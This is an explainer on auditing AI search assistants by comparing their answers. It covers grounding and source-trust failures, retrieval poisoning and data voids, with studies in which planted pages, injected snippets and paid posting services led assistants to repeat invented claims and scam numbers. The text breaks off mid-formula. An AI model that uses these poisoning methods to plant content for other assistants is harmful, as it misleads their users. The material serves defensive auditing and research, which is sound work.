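# Finding grounding and source-trust failures by comparing AI assistants on identical queries

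## AI assistants that search the web, and testing without an answer key

An AI assistant with web search is a chat or search product that retrieves pages from the web and writes an answer from them. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude all do this. Each is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Each product also has a search system, a way of ranking the results, and a display that puts links beside the answer. Researchers also call these products answer engines. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines an answer engine as a system that takes a question in ordinary language and returns a written answer whose claims it attributes to a set of web sources.

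An assistant may link to a page that does not support the sentence beside the link, or it may accurately repeat the contents of an unreliable page. Anyone who already had the right answer could catch both mistakes, but nobody has written down the right answers to most of the questions people ask assistants. Software testers faced the same problem decades ago and found two ways around it. They could give several programs the same input, or give one program several related inputs, and look for inconsistent results. Testers can apply both methods to assistants by sending one question to many of them, varying its wording in controlled ways, and investigating the differences that have no harmless explanation.

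### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a haulier asks an assistant, "What is the weight limit on Ostrey Bridge?" The bridge is invented, but real systems follow the steps described below.

An AI assistant that can search the web may not search at all. Anthropic lets Claude decide from the prompt when to search, and Claude can search several times within one request. A model that does not search answers using what it retained from its training text.

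If the assistant does search, it rarely sends the haulier's words unchanged. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, search for a particular compound and a conference. Google uses the term query fan-out for a set of related searches that the model issues at once. A question about a weedy lawn, for example, becomes one search for herbicides, another for removal without chemicals and a third for prevention. The haulier's question might become "Ostrey Bridge weight limit 2026" and "Ostrey council lorry restriction". Rewriting can also add details the user never typed, such as a city that ChatGPT infers from the user's IP address or a saved memory that the user is vegan.

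Users can't see most of this, but some programming interfaces expose it. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet service through the interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini, repeatedly over eleven days. For ChatGPT, they could record both the searches and the list of pages returned. ChatGPT wrote about four searches per question, kept 43% of the question's words, and added a brand the user had not named to 28% of its searches. It consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. The study measured live services, but it used the small models that the interfaces offered (GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT), and the consumer apps may behave differently.

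Companies describe only in outline how their assistants then sort the retrieved pages. OpenAI says that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors". Laboratory systems give a better idea of the mechanics. The engine in *SAGEO Arena* (2026) splits each page into passages and attaches the page's structural information to each one. A fast search gathers candidate passages, and a slower model ranks them by scoring each passage together with the query. In the pipeline that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the system next removes duplicates, tries to cover different aspects of the question, and favours recent or specialised sources. The remaining text becomes the context that the model uses when it writes.

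Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. A page's position alone explains part of this gap. When they placed each of eight sources in every position, the model behind ChatGPT cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. The model behind Gemini showed no such effect. Two assistants given identical pages may therefore cite different ones.

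In the last step of the pipeline just described, the model writes the answer and its citations together. The system instructs it to answer from the context and to cite a source for each claim, but nothing in that step checks whether it has complied. All 22,315 links that Chen and Koudas collected from ChatGPT in their replay led to pages that its own search had returned, so the assistant was not making up addresses in their data. However, citation studies reviewed in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found links that did not support the statements beside them, and OpenAI warns that citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect".

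### Three ways to get the bridge wrong

Let the truth be that Ostrey's council set a limit of 7.5 tonnes in October and published a notice to that effect.

In one wrong answer, the assistant links to the notice and writes that the limit is 7.5 tonnes and that the council will lift it in March, but the notice gives no end date. This is a grounding failure, which means that the answer states something its source pages do not support. The council may really intend to lift the limit in March, but a reader who follows the link cannot confirm it. Unsupported statements are common. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, no cited page named that brand. These brands probably came from the model's memory, because ChatGPT was much more likely to name brands that its model also recommended with search switched off.

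In another wrong answer, the assistant reports a limit of 18 tonnes and links to a travel site full of machine-written filler that gives the same figure. This is a source-trust failure because the assistant reported its source accurately but gave it more weight than it deserved. A checker who only compares answers with the pages they cite will miss the error. The figure may be an old one that nobody corrected, or somebody may have published it so that assistants would pick it up, which is known as retrieval poisoning.

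The assistant can also skip the search and answer 17 tonnes, a figure from its training text. This error involves no source, so a checker has no page to compare the answer with. In the 90 days of daily collection that Chen and Koudas ran before their replay, 31% of ChatGPT's answers on home internet had no citation.

The three answers look much alike to the haulier, but they need different fixes. Checking claims more strictly against the pages would prevent the invented March date but not the 18-tonne figure. Fixing that figure requires better judgement of sources.

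### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of judging an output without an oracle. Elaine Weyuker, an early writer on the subject, gave the example of programs that people write because they don't already know the answer.

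The problem is severe for assistants because their correct answers change with the news. If the council lifts the 7.5-tonne limit, an answer key written in October becomes wrong. The answers are also free text. "7.5 tonnes", "nothing over seven and a half tonnes" and "closed to most lorries" could all be acceptable, but a program that compares strings would count them as three different results. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) name this open-endedness as a main reason why conventional tests fail on language models. They add that a model can respond differently to an identical prompt even when it is set always to choose the most probable next word.

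Chen and Koudas put 706 questions to three assistants daily over 90 days, across two markets, and collected 158,099 answers. If checking one answer against its sources took ten minutes, one person would need about thirteen working years to check them all. An auditor can therefore read only a small part of such a collection and needs a way to choose which part.

### Two remedies from 1998

William McKeeman worked on compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run. He called evaluating results the "ugliest problem in testing". McKeeman (1998) described his remedy in *Differential Testing for Software*, based on his experience at the computer maker DIGITAL. The method was to generate C programs at random, feed each one to several compilers, and compare the results. If one compiler's result differed from the others', he had found a possible bug without having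 to work out the right result. The method uses computer time to save human effort. McKeeman likened it to particle physics, where researchers go through millions of dull events to find a few interesting ones.

The name differential testing dates from that work, but the idea of checking one program against another is older. Barr and colleagues credit Davis and Weyuker with the pseudo-oracle, a second version of a program that a separate team writes independently. They also describe N-version programming, in which several versions run side by side and a vote decides which output to use. An important difference for assistants is that a vote treats the majority as correct, whereas McKeeman's comparison only picks out a case for somebody to examine.

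Metamorphic testing compares a program with itself. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed building new test cases out of old ones whose output had looked fine. The sine function has become a standard illustration. Suppose a program calculates sin x to a great many digits, and a tester wants to know whether its result for x = 1.234 is right. No table goes that far. But trigonometry guarantees that

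sin(π − x) = sin x

for every x. So the tester runs the program on 1.234, runs it again on π − 1.234, and compares. If the two results differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester has exposed a fault without ever knowing sin 1.234.

An equation of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Zheng and colleagues define it generally as a relation R that must hold among several inputs and their outputs,

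R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n at least 2,

if the program computes f correctly. Some of the inputs are source inputs, which the tester picks freely, and the rest are follow-up inputs, which the tester derives from them. In the sine example x₁ = 1.234, x₂ = π − x₁, and the relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂). Relations need not come from trigonometry. One case that Chen and colleagues worked through is a program for finding the shortest route in a network, where nobody can verify the answer by hand once the network is large. If every road runs in both directions, the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a, and a faulty program may well give two different figures.

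Passing such a test proves little, since a program that returned zero for every input would also satisfy the sine relation. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct behaviour, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. The sine relation, allowing for rounding, is complete but not sound, because it accepts all correct programs and many incorrect ones.

### From compilers to assistants

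Comparing assistants is neither complete nor sound. Two correct answers may differ, and two wrong answers may match.

Correct answers differ because assistants have no common specification. McKeeman's compilers had one, the C Standard, but he still got false positives because the Standard leaves some choices to whoever builds the compiler. His system dealt with many of these by generating the test again with checks inserted when two compilers disagreed, and discarding it if the program broke the Standard's rules. No comparable document specifies how much detail an answer about a bridge should contain, whether "weight limit" means the limit per axle or for the whole vehicle, or which of two respectable sources an assistant should prefer. The inputs are also hard to equalise, because location and saved memories can alter the searches. An assistant's results also vary between runs. Chen and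 Koudas found that between two runs of the same question on the same day, only 15% of the pages ChatGPT cited in either run appeared in both, and its searches had less than 3% in common.

McKeeman's method relies on differences being rare. Very few tests of usable software produce one, so each is worth investigating. He thought the technique best suited to programs whose quality was already under control, and warned that a stream of bug reports could take effort better spent elsewhere. Assistants' answers differ in some way on nearly every query, so an auditor who investigated every difference would be back to reading everything. The auditor therefore has to separate ordinary variation from differences that point to a fault.

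Agreement between assistants is also weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between compilers. Regehr, whose group had reported about 300 compiler bugs, wrote that the group had never seen two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. Two assistants can give the same wrong answer because they read the same bad page.

Metamorphic relations also become weaker when applied to assistants. It is a theorem that sin(π − x) equals sin x, but only an expectation about language that an assistant should give the same limit for "Ostrey Bridge" and "the bridge at Ostrey". The expectation is a good one, but it would fail if Ostrey had two bridges. There are precedents for using such weaker relations. Barr and colleagues describe tests of Google and Yahoo! based on the rule that a search for either of two things should return at least as many pages as a search for one of them. They also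 report a version of the method for programs whose output varies from run to run, in which the tester checks the relation by statistical analysis of the outputs.

To audit assistants, the auditor sends them all the same set of questions, called a query panel. Each question is sent several times, from the same place and with saved memories switched off, and the auditor keeps the answers, the links and copies of the cited pages. The repeats show how much each assistant varies when nothing has changed, which is called the noise floor. Software then compares the assistants' answers claim by claim and their sources page by page. The auditor also sends reworded questions whose effect on the answer is predictable. The audit flags any difference that exceeds the noise floor and any reworded question whose answer does not match the prediction. If three assistants put the limit on Ostrey Bridge at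 7.5 tonnes and a fourth puts it at 18, the three could still be wrong, because they may all have copied one mistaken page. A person has to open the cited pages, find the council's notice, and decide whether the cause was an unsupported claim, a bad source, the model's own error, or confusion with a second bridge.

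## How planted and unreliable pages reach an answer

The travel site that gives 18 tonnes for Ostrey Bridge can mislead the haulier only if two things happen. The assistant's search has to return the site, and the model has to use the figure when it writes. Let R be the event that an assistant retrieves a given bad page, and U the event that its answer uses the page's claim. A model cannot use a page it has not received, so

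P(U) = P(R) × P(U | R),

where P(U | R) is the chance that the answer uses the claim when the page is among those retrieved. An assistant that retrieves the travel site for half of all questions about the bridge, and then uses its figure two times in five, will give the wrong limit in 20% of its answers.

P(R) depends mostly on the search system and its ranking, and P(U | R) mostly on the model and its instructions. If ChatGPT gave 18 tonnes and Gemini gave 7.5, Gemini's search may not have returned the travel site, or Gemini may have received it and used the council's notice instead. An audit should flag ChatGPT's answer in either case, but nobody can tell from the two answers alone which part of ChatGPT needs repair.

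### Measuring the two factors

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured both factors on three open-source deep-research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. A deep-research agent splits a question into many searches and writes a long report from the results. The team ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or finding a Mexican restaurant in Austin. The team's software intercepted real Google results before they reached the agent. Whenever the results included a chosen discussion page, the software added about 13 words to that page's snippet, recommending an invented product or business. This laboratory simulation left the web itself unchanged. The team did not try the attack on commercial assistants, because that would have meant publishing false content where real users could find it.

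| Agent | Altered page retrieved | Invented name in report, if retrieved | Invented name in report, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Multiplying the first two percentages in each row gives the last one, to within rounding. Reports named the invented product only when the agent had retrieved the altered page. The retrieval rates are high partly because the team chose pages that the agents already retrieved often. A new page on an unknown site would start with a much lower rate.

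Zhang and colleagues call retrieval the bottleneck. That is true of citations on Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time it received it. But retrieval only partly explains how often Co-STORM mentioned the invented name. It capped the rate at 60.6%, and half of the reports that could have named the product did not.

Both factors also varied by topic. Co-STORM and STORM never retrieved the altered page on two topics about food supplements. They did retrieve it on cryptocurrency, but the invented currency appeared in only 30% of Co-STORM's exposed reports and none of STORM's. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 67% of Co-STORM's exposed reports and 100% of STORM's. The researchers guess that models treat an unknown currency as more suspect than an unknown roadside-assistance company.

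A poisoned report is hard to spot by comparing whole texts, because most of it is unchanged. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, Co-STORM's poisoned reports scored 0.857 on average against clean reports on the same question. Clean reports on different questions within one topic scored only 0.723 against each other. That baseline is lenient, and comparing two clean runs of the same question would have been fairer. Still, one extra restaurant in a list of five will hardly change the score for a whole text, which is a good reason for an auditor to compare answers claim by claim.

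A bad page can also reach an answer without an attacker planting it. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old joke from Reddit. The joke reached the answer through the same two steps as a planted page.

### An invented concept on ten live assistants

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published test pages on harmless subjects and then monitored live products. First, to find out what the assistants normally cite, they put 120 questions, roughly half in Chinese and half in English, to ten assistants in March 2026: ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese products. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 web domains. The top 20 domains supplied 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Baidu's Wenxin, though the most-cited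 domains differed a good deal between assistants.

On average, 8.2 of each assistant's ten most-cited domains accepted posts from ordinary users. The researchers opened new accounts on 22 publishing services behind frequently cited domains and found only low or moderate barriers to registering and posting on 15 of them. An assistant may therefore cite a page that no one has checked, even when it cites that domain constantly.

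For the main experiment the team invented an engineering method, the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which supposedly reduced cavitation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. They had to be sure that no assistant knew of it already, so they defined a score for prior knowledge of a topic t,

PKD(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t),

where N is the number of assistants and Sᵢ(t) is 1 if assistant i makes at least one specific factual claim about the topic and 0 if it does not. They required a score below 0.05. With ten assistants a single knowledgeable answer would have produced 0.1, so in practice the rule demanded complete ignorance. They also wrote markers into the articles, meaning distinctive names, phrases or numbers that appeared nowhere else, such as the initials of a non-existent institute. A marker in a later answer shows that the planted text got through, even if the answer has no link to it.

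Eight of the ten assistants cited the invented concept within seven days, while Qwen and DeepSeek never did. The delay ranged from 24 hours to more than five days. ByteDance's Doubao cited the concept on the first day, while citations from ChatGPT and Wenxin built up more slowly over days three to five. Someone comparing the ten assistants on the second day would have seen them disagree, and could easily have credited the slower ones with better judgement when they had not yet retrieved the page. The researchers deleted the articles after eleven days, but Doubao and several other assistants kept citing them, at lower rates, until measurement stopped on day 15.

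Once an assistant had cited a planted article, it cited one in 62.9% of its answers about the concept from that day on, and 32.2% of those answers contained a marker. These figures exclude the days before the first citation and assistants that never cited a planted article. Across the whole week, and with two less successful topics included, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker. The figures for single assistants are rough. ChatGPT's 35% citation rate, for example, comes from 20 answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 57%.

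The gap between citing planted articles and repeating their markers varied widely between assistants. Doubao cited planted articles in 85.7% of its answers after the first citation and repeated a marker in 65.7%. Perplexity cited them in 37.1% and repeated no markers. An auditor who counted only links would conclude that Perplexity had a substantial problem with this concept, even though its readers saw none of the distinctive claims.

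Liu and colleagues then repeated the exercise with ten more invented subjects, including a toy, a bookstore and a television show. They published three posts on each subject and asked all ten assistants three questions a day about each subject for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted article and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker. These percentages include every day and every assistant, so the comparable earlier figure is 17.5%.

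The average conceals very uneven results:

| Invented subject | Answers citing a planted article | Assistants citing it, of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Photography project | 58.1% | 8 |
| Snack shop | 51.0% | 7 |
| Theme park | 32.4% | 5 |
| Smart-home device | 22.4% | 3 |
| Aroma storage box | 0% | 0 |

The assistants seem to have failed to retrieve the planted posts about the storage box. When the researchers read the answers, the assistants appeared to have misread or rewritten the product's name and so searched for the wrong thing. DeepSeek cited no planted posts on any of the ten subjects. It cited many pages in the March survey, so it was searching, but the experiment cannot show whether its search missed the planted posts or found them and its model did not cite them.

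The team found 13 firms that advertised visibility in AI answers, and paid one of them $14 to publicise an invented imaging technique. The firm put up 13 posts within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. The team made only one purchase, so the result shows that the service can work but not how often it does.

### Data voids

Nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which made it a data void, a topic or search phrase on which little or no reliable content exists. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the idea for ordinary search engines. Someone who looks up a strange phrase there sees an odd list of blogs and forums and may grow suspicious, but an assistant turns the same thin results into fluent paragraphs.

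Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, built 56 data voids and filled each with one page. The pages followed five patterns from Golebiewski and boyd's work: attaching a false claim to a recent event, defining a made-up term, giving an obsolete term a new meaning, renaming a familiar concept, or answering a loaded question that assumed a conspiracy. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red.

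The team asked about every void in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. They used ChatGPT through its website, and Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro through APIs, after checking that these behaved like the consumer versions. With three assistants, three tones and 56 voids, they collected 504 answers. For comparison, before publishing any pages, they had asked ChatGPT neutral questions about 23 of the voids. It denied the claim in 17 cases and connected it to a real concept in the other six. Three of those six answers contained unsupported statements with no citation, so ChatGPT had produced likely grounding failures without any planted page to retrieve.

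The researchers sorted the answers by whether the planted page's content appeared and whether a link to it did.

| Outcome | Content in the answer | Link to the page | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Yes | Yes | 144 (28.6%) |
| Used | Yes | No | 5 (1.0%) |
| Listed | No | Yes | 7 (1.4%) |
| Absent | No | No | 348 (69.0%) |

The team counted the first three outcomes as successes for the attacker, 31% in all. That rate depends on the mix of pages they built. Fifteen of the 56 pages were hard for search engines to find and appeared in no answers. Without them, the rate is 42.3%. The count also comes from a single day, 25 days after publication. The team chose that day because more than 80% of each assistant's outcomes matched its previous run, though up to a fifth could still have changed overnight.

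"Used" outcomes are hard to audit because the claim appears in the answer without a link to its source. They were rare here, and all five came from Gemini. "Absent" is ambiguous because the assistant may never have retrieved the page, or may have retrieved it and ignored it, and an auditor can't tell which from the answer alone. Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT's web page exposes the list of retrieved pages in a log behind the display. An auditor who has such a list can estimate P(R) and P(U | R) separately, but otherwise can observe only their product.

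Guerra and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three assistants overall. Planted content appeared in 33% of Gemini's answers and 30% each of ChatGPT's and Sonar Pro's. But which assistant repeated it more often depended on the pages. On one group of 21 pages, the content reached 43% of ChatGPT's answers and 14% of Gemini's. On another group of 20, with different hosting, it reached 38% of ChatGPT's and 78% of Gemini's. Comparing assistants can reveal failures like these because one assistant's mistake stands out against another's correct answer. It would not have revealed the pages that fooled all three. For example, all three assistants cited, in every tone, a page that falsely presented green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi as coordinated political branding.

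Planted content appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 34% of answers to excited ones, differences that chance could explain. Tone had a clearer effect on warnings. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 40 (26.8%) hedged in some way, for example by adding that no official source confirmed the claim. The share that hedged was 41% for sceptical questions but 16% for neutral ones, and most people presumably ask neutrally. In an audit, a missing warning is therefore no sign that a claim is well supported. Software that compares answers should also record hedges, since "the aircraft are red" and "one unconfirmed page says the aircraft are red" are different claims.

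The kind of void mattered more than the user's tone. False claims attached to a recent event had 3.6 times the average odds of success, while loaded questions had 0.3 times the average. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a preference for recent pages helps false claims about fresh news and that loaded questions may trigger safeguards, but they tested neither explanation. After they accounted for every factor they controlled, 37% of the remaining variation lay between individual voids. An auditor's results from a few test questions on one subject are therefore likely to be a poor guide to the next subject.

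### Topics with good pages

In the seven-day experiment by Liu and colleagues, planted articles were less successful on two topics. One was whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, a subject people have already written a great deal about. Only three of the ten assistants ever cited the planted articles on it. After their first citation, those three cited them in 18.8% of answers, compared with 62.9% for the invented concept, and markers appeared in three of 85 answers. Existing pages seem to have crowded the planted ones out of the results, and to have diluted their influence when they did appear.

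The other topic, an invented ergonomic keyboard, complicates this explanation. It was as new to the web as the Cactus Gravity Protocol, yet again only three assistants cited it, in 36.4% of answers after the first citation, with markers in 4.7%. The team's questions about it included comparisons and buying decisions, and there are many real keyboards to write about. The novelty of a name probably matters less than whether good pages answer the same question. The experiment cannot settle this because, as the researchers acknowledge, the topics differed in novelty, competition and type of question. Guerra and colleagues left well-covered topics out of their study for a similar reason. A fair test would have to hold the subject constant and vary only the amount of good material.

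Good coverage also protects less when the attacker adds text to an existing page. The agents in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues had plenty of genuine pages about restaurants in Austin, and the added text made up between 0.1% and 3.1% of the words they retrieved. Co-STORM still recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, alongside real ones. Competition from other pages had little effect on P(R) because the page containing the false sentence was already in the results. It also had little effect at the second step, perhaps because a list can include another restaurant without contradiction and no genuine page states that Sol Azteca does not exist. A bridge, by contrast, has only one weight limit, so an 18-tonne figure would contradict the council's notice if the assistant retrieved both, which would at least give the model a reason to choose between them.

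### Cases from 2026

BBC reporter Thomas Germain ran a test on a subject where nobody was likely to contradict him. He published a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then repeated the claim that he excelled at it, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. He also described the test in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo noted that Google's data showed practically no search interest in the topic, which fits a data void but does not prove that there were no competing pages. Because the two assistants repeated the same invention despite coming from different companies, an auditor who compared only those two would have seen them agree.

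After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, a Reddit community on medical supplements recognised that outsiders were planting content there to influence AI answers, and it changed its moderation. The researchers then simulated such an attack with 460 questions adapted from related communities. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 21.5% of them and recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports. In the main experiment, it had retrieved the altered page for 60.6% of questions. Once it had retrieved altered text, it used it 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment, so the attack succeeded less often almost entirely because Co-STORM retrieved the text less often.

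On 25 June 2026 Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported that the search engine's AI answers had falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. Vance's death from rabies was a running joke on a Reddit forum whose members try to feed misinformation to AI models. Mirchandani (2026), in *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and its AI*, treated the episode as a case of coordinated misinformation fooling an assistant. Dellinger partly blamed the assistant, which he said had combined several sources badly and made up connections between them. If he is right, one answer contained both a source-trust failure, because it relied on the forum, and a grounding failure, because it made claims found in none of its sources.

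Few subjects have more reliable coverage than the President of the United States, so the void must have been specific to the phrase. News organisations do not publish articles to say that a living politician has not died of rabies, so a search for those words would mostly find pages by the people who had made the story up. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, so an auditor could put the same question to another assistant that uses the same model with a different search system. If that assistant answered correctly, the search results would be the first place to look for the fault.

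## Comparing the answers of several assistants

An auditor who puts one question to several assistants needs a fixed procedure for deciding which differences a person should review. Customer support numbers are a good example because short answers are easy to compare and a wrong number can cost the caller money. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that scammers have planted phone numbers on the web for 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa and Chase. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeat the numbers, and callers reach professional-sounding agents who charge far more than the official fees. When three Israeli security researchers reported this to OpenAI, the company closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

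### The procedure

Suppose an auditor asks eight assistants for the support number of Brindle Air, an invented airline. The comparison then runs as follows.

1. Open a new session on each assistant, with saved memories off, and send all eight the same text within a few minutes.
2. Split each answer into single claims.
3. For each claim, decide whether each of the other answers supports it, contradicts it or is silent about it.
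4. Put equivalent answers to the question into one group, and keep a separate group for "nothing found".
5. Calculate how much the assistants disagree.
6. Find the outlier, meaning the assistant whose answer conflicts with the most others.
7. Send the question to a person, together with all the competing answers and the pages they cite.

The close timing matters because the assistants and the web both change. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu, 2025) calls a set of models consistent if every pair compared gives responses with the same meaning to prompts with the same meaning. This definition assumes that the models don't change during questioning. An audit of assistants also has to assume that the searchable pages don't change. Some assistants took days longer than others to cite the planted articles on the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so answers collected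 on different days may differ for that reason alone.

Splitting the answers into claims takes more than cutting them at full stops. On its own, "It closes at six on Fridays" is unclear, so the software has to rewrite it as "Brindle Air's support line closes at six on Fridays". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets three requirements. Each claim must follow from the original text, each must keep the context that affects whether it is true, and together the claims must cover everything in the text that can be verified. The paper's extraction method, Claimify, also identifies sentences that have several plausible readings when the context doesn't show which is meant. Of the claims it extracted, 99% followed from the text.

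Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, measured how much the splitting helps. Their system, FINCH-ZK, compares one model's answer with ten answers that four other models wrote to versions of the same prompt. They ran it on 847 ChatGPT answers in which people had already marked the errors. It flagged 53% of the answers that contained an error when it compared them sentence by sentence, and 32% when it compared whole answers. The models had no web search, so the experiment tests the comparison method but not live assistants.

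Ordinary code is mostly enough for grouping phone numbers, since it can strip out spaces and convert country codes. It should also strip out emojis and unusual characters, which the scammers that Globes describes put into their numbers to get past filters. Longer answers need to be compared by meaning. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) takes several answers from each of two models and scores, pair by pair, whether one answer entails the other, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. If software groups answers using these pairs, a vague answer can bring contradictory answers into the same group. "About 7 tonnes" might match both "6.8 tonnes" and "7.5 tonnes", so the software should add an answer to a group only if it matches every answer already there.

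### Scoring the disagreement

Let n be the number of assistants and n_g the number in group g. Pairwise disagreement is the share of all pairs of assistants whose answers fall into different groups,

D = 1 − Σ n_g(n_g − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. With p_g = n_g/n as the share of assistants in group g, it is

H = −Σ p_g log₂ p_g,

measured in bits. It is zero if all eight assistants give the same answer and 3 bits if they give eight different ones.

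Say that five assistants give number A for Brindle Air, one gives number B, and two report that they found nothing. The shares are 5/8, 1/8 and 2/8, so

H = 0.42 + 0.38 + 0.50 = 1.30 bits.

If seven assistants give a number that scammers planted and one gives the true number, the shares are 7/8 and 1/8, and H is only 0.54 bits.

| Answers from eight assistants | Entropy | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
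| Five give A, one gives B, two find nothing | 1.30 bits | 61% |
| Seven give the planted number, one gives the true one | 0.54 bits | 25% |
| Seven give the true number, one gives the planted one | 0.54 bits | 25% |
| One gives a number, seven find nothing | 0.54 bits | 25% |
| Eight give the planted number | 0 bits | 0% |

If A is the true number, the answers with the highest score mislead users of only one assistant. The successful scam misleads users of seven but scores less than half as much, and if it fools the eighth assistant too, it triggers no alarm. Both formulas use only the sizes of the groups, so swapping the true number with the planted one doesn't change the scores. In the scam, step 6 of the procedure also picks out the one assistant that got the number right.

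Software that turns the comparison into a verdict can therefore get everything backwards. FINCH-ZK scores each comparison 0 for support, 0.5 for silence and 1 for contradiction, then takes a weighted average. A contradiction has a weight of 4, support 2 and silence 1. The system marks a sentence as accurate if the average is 0.33 or less and as contradicted if it is 0.67 or more. Under this rule each copy of the planted number has six answers in support and one against, so its score is

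(6 × 2 × 0 + 1 × 4 × 1) / (6 × 2 + 1 × 4) = 0.25,

and it passes as accurate. The other seven answers all contradict the true number, which scores 1 and fails. Goel and colleagues warn that agreement between models may amplify biases they share.

An auditor can use disagreement to find questions worth checking, but not to determine which assistant is wrong. Whoever receives the Brindle Air question should look up the number on the airline's own website before reading the arguments for either answer. The auditor also shouldn't sort the queue by entropy alone, because that would rank the successful scam below many harmless mix-ups.

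### When most assistants find nothing

The procedure has a separate group for answers reporting that a search did not find a detail, such as Brindle Air's phone number. These answers contain information about what the web offers, unlike an answer that gives Brindle Air's opening hours and simply omits the number.

If one assistant confidently gives a number and seven find nothing, the question may fall into a data void that somebody has filled with a single page. An auditor who discarded the seven abstentions as missing data would have only one answer left, and the entropy would drop from 0.54 bits to zero. The pattern is only a plausible sign of a void, because the confident assistant may have a better search system that found the airline's real contact page.

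The weight an auditor gives an abstention should also depend on how often the assistant abstains. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compared nine Chinese systems (search engines, AI overviews and language models). When they gave a definite answer, their accuracy was similar, between 73.2% and 78.9%. But the search engines gave a definite answer to more than 83% of queries, and the language model Qwen-Max to less than 43%. Qwen-Max was the most accurate of the nine when it answered, but the least accurate if abstentions counted as errors. "Nothing found" is therefore much stronger evidence that good pages are scarce when it comes from a system that nearly always answers.

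### Why ask more than one assistant?

Asking one assistant the same question repeatedly would be simpler, but it only exposes answers that the assistant produces more or less at random, not a wrong answer that it gives every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, using five small models on ten tasks that called for long answers. They compared the similarity between different models' answers with the similarity among each model's own answers. Disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers precisely in the cases where a model kept repeating itself. The method needs only the text of the answers, so an auditor could apply it to consumer products.

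Comparing several assistants may be only modestly better than questioning one repeatedly, though. When Goel and colleagues drew all ten comparison answers from one model instead of four, the share of flawed answers that FINCH-ZK caught fell from 53% to 52%, and the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 84% to 77%. Live assistants also use different search systems, which the experiment did not test. Those differences could make comparisons between assistants more informative than these results suggest.

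Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, detect confident errors without asking the second model for an answer at all. One model, the generator, answers a question. The researchers then feed the question and the answer to another model, the verifier, and record the probability it assigns to each token, a word or piece of a word, given everything before it. Their cross-model perplexity is

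CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

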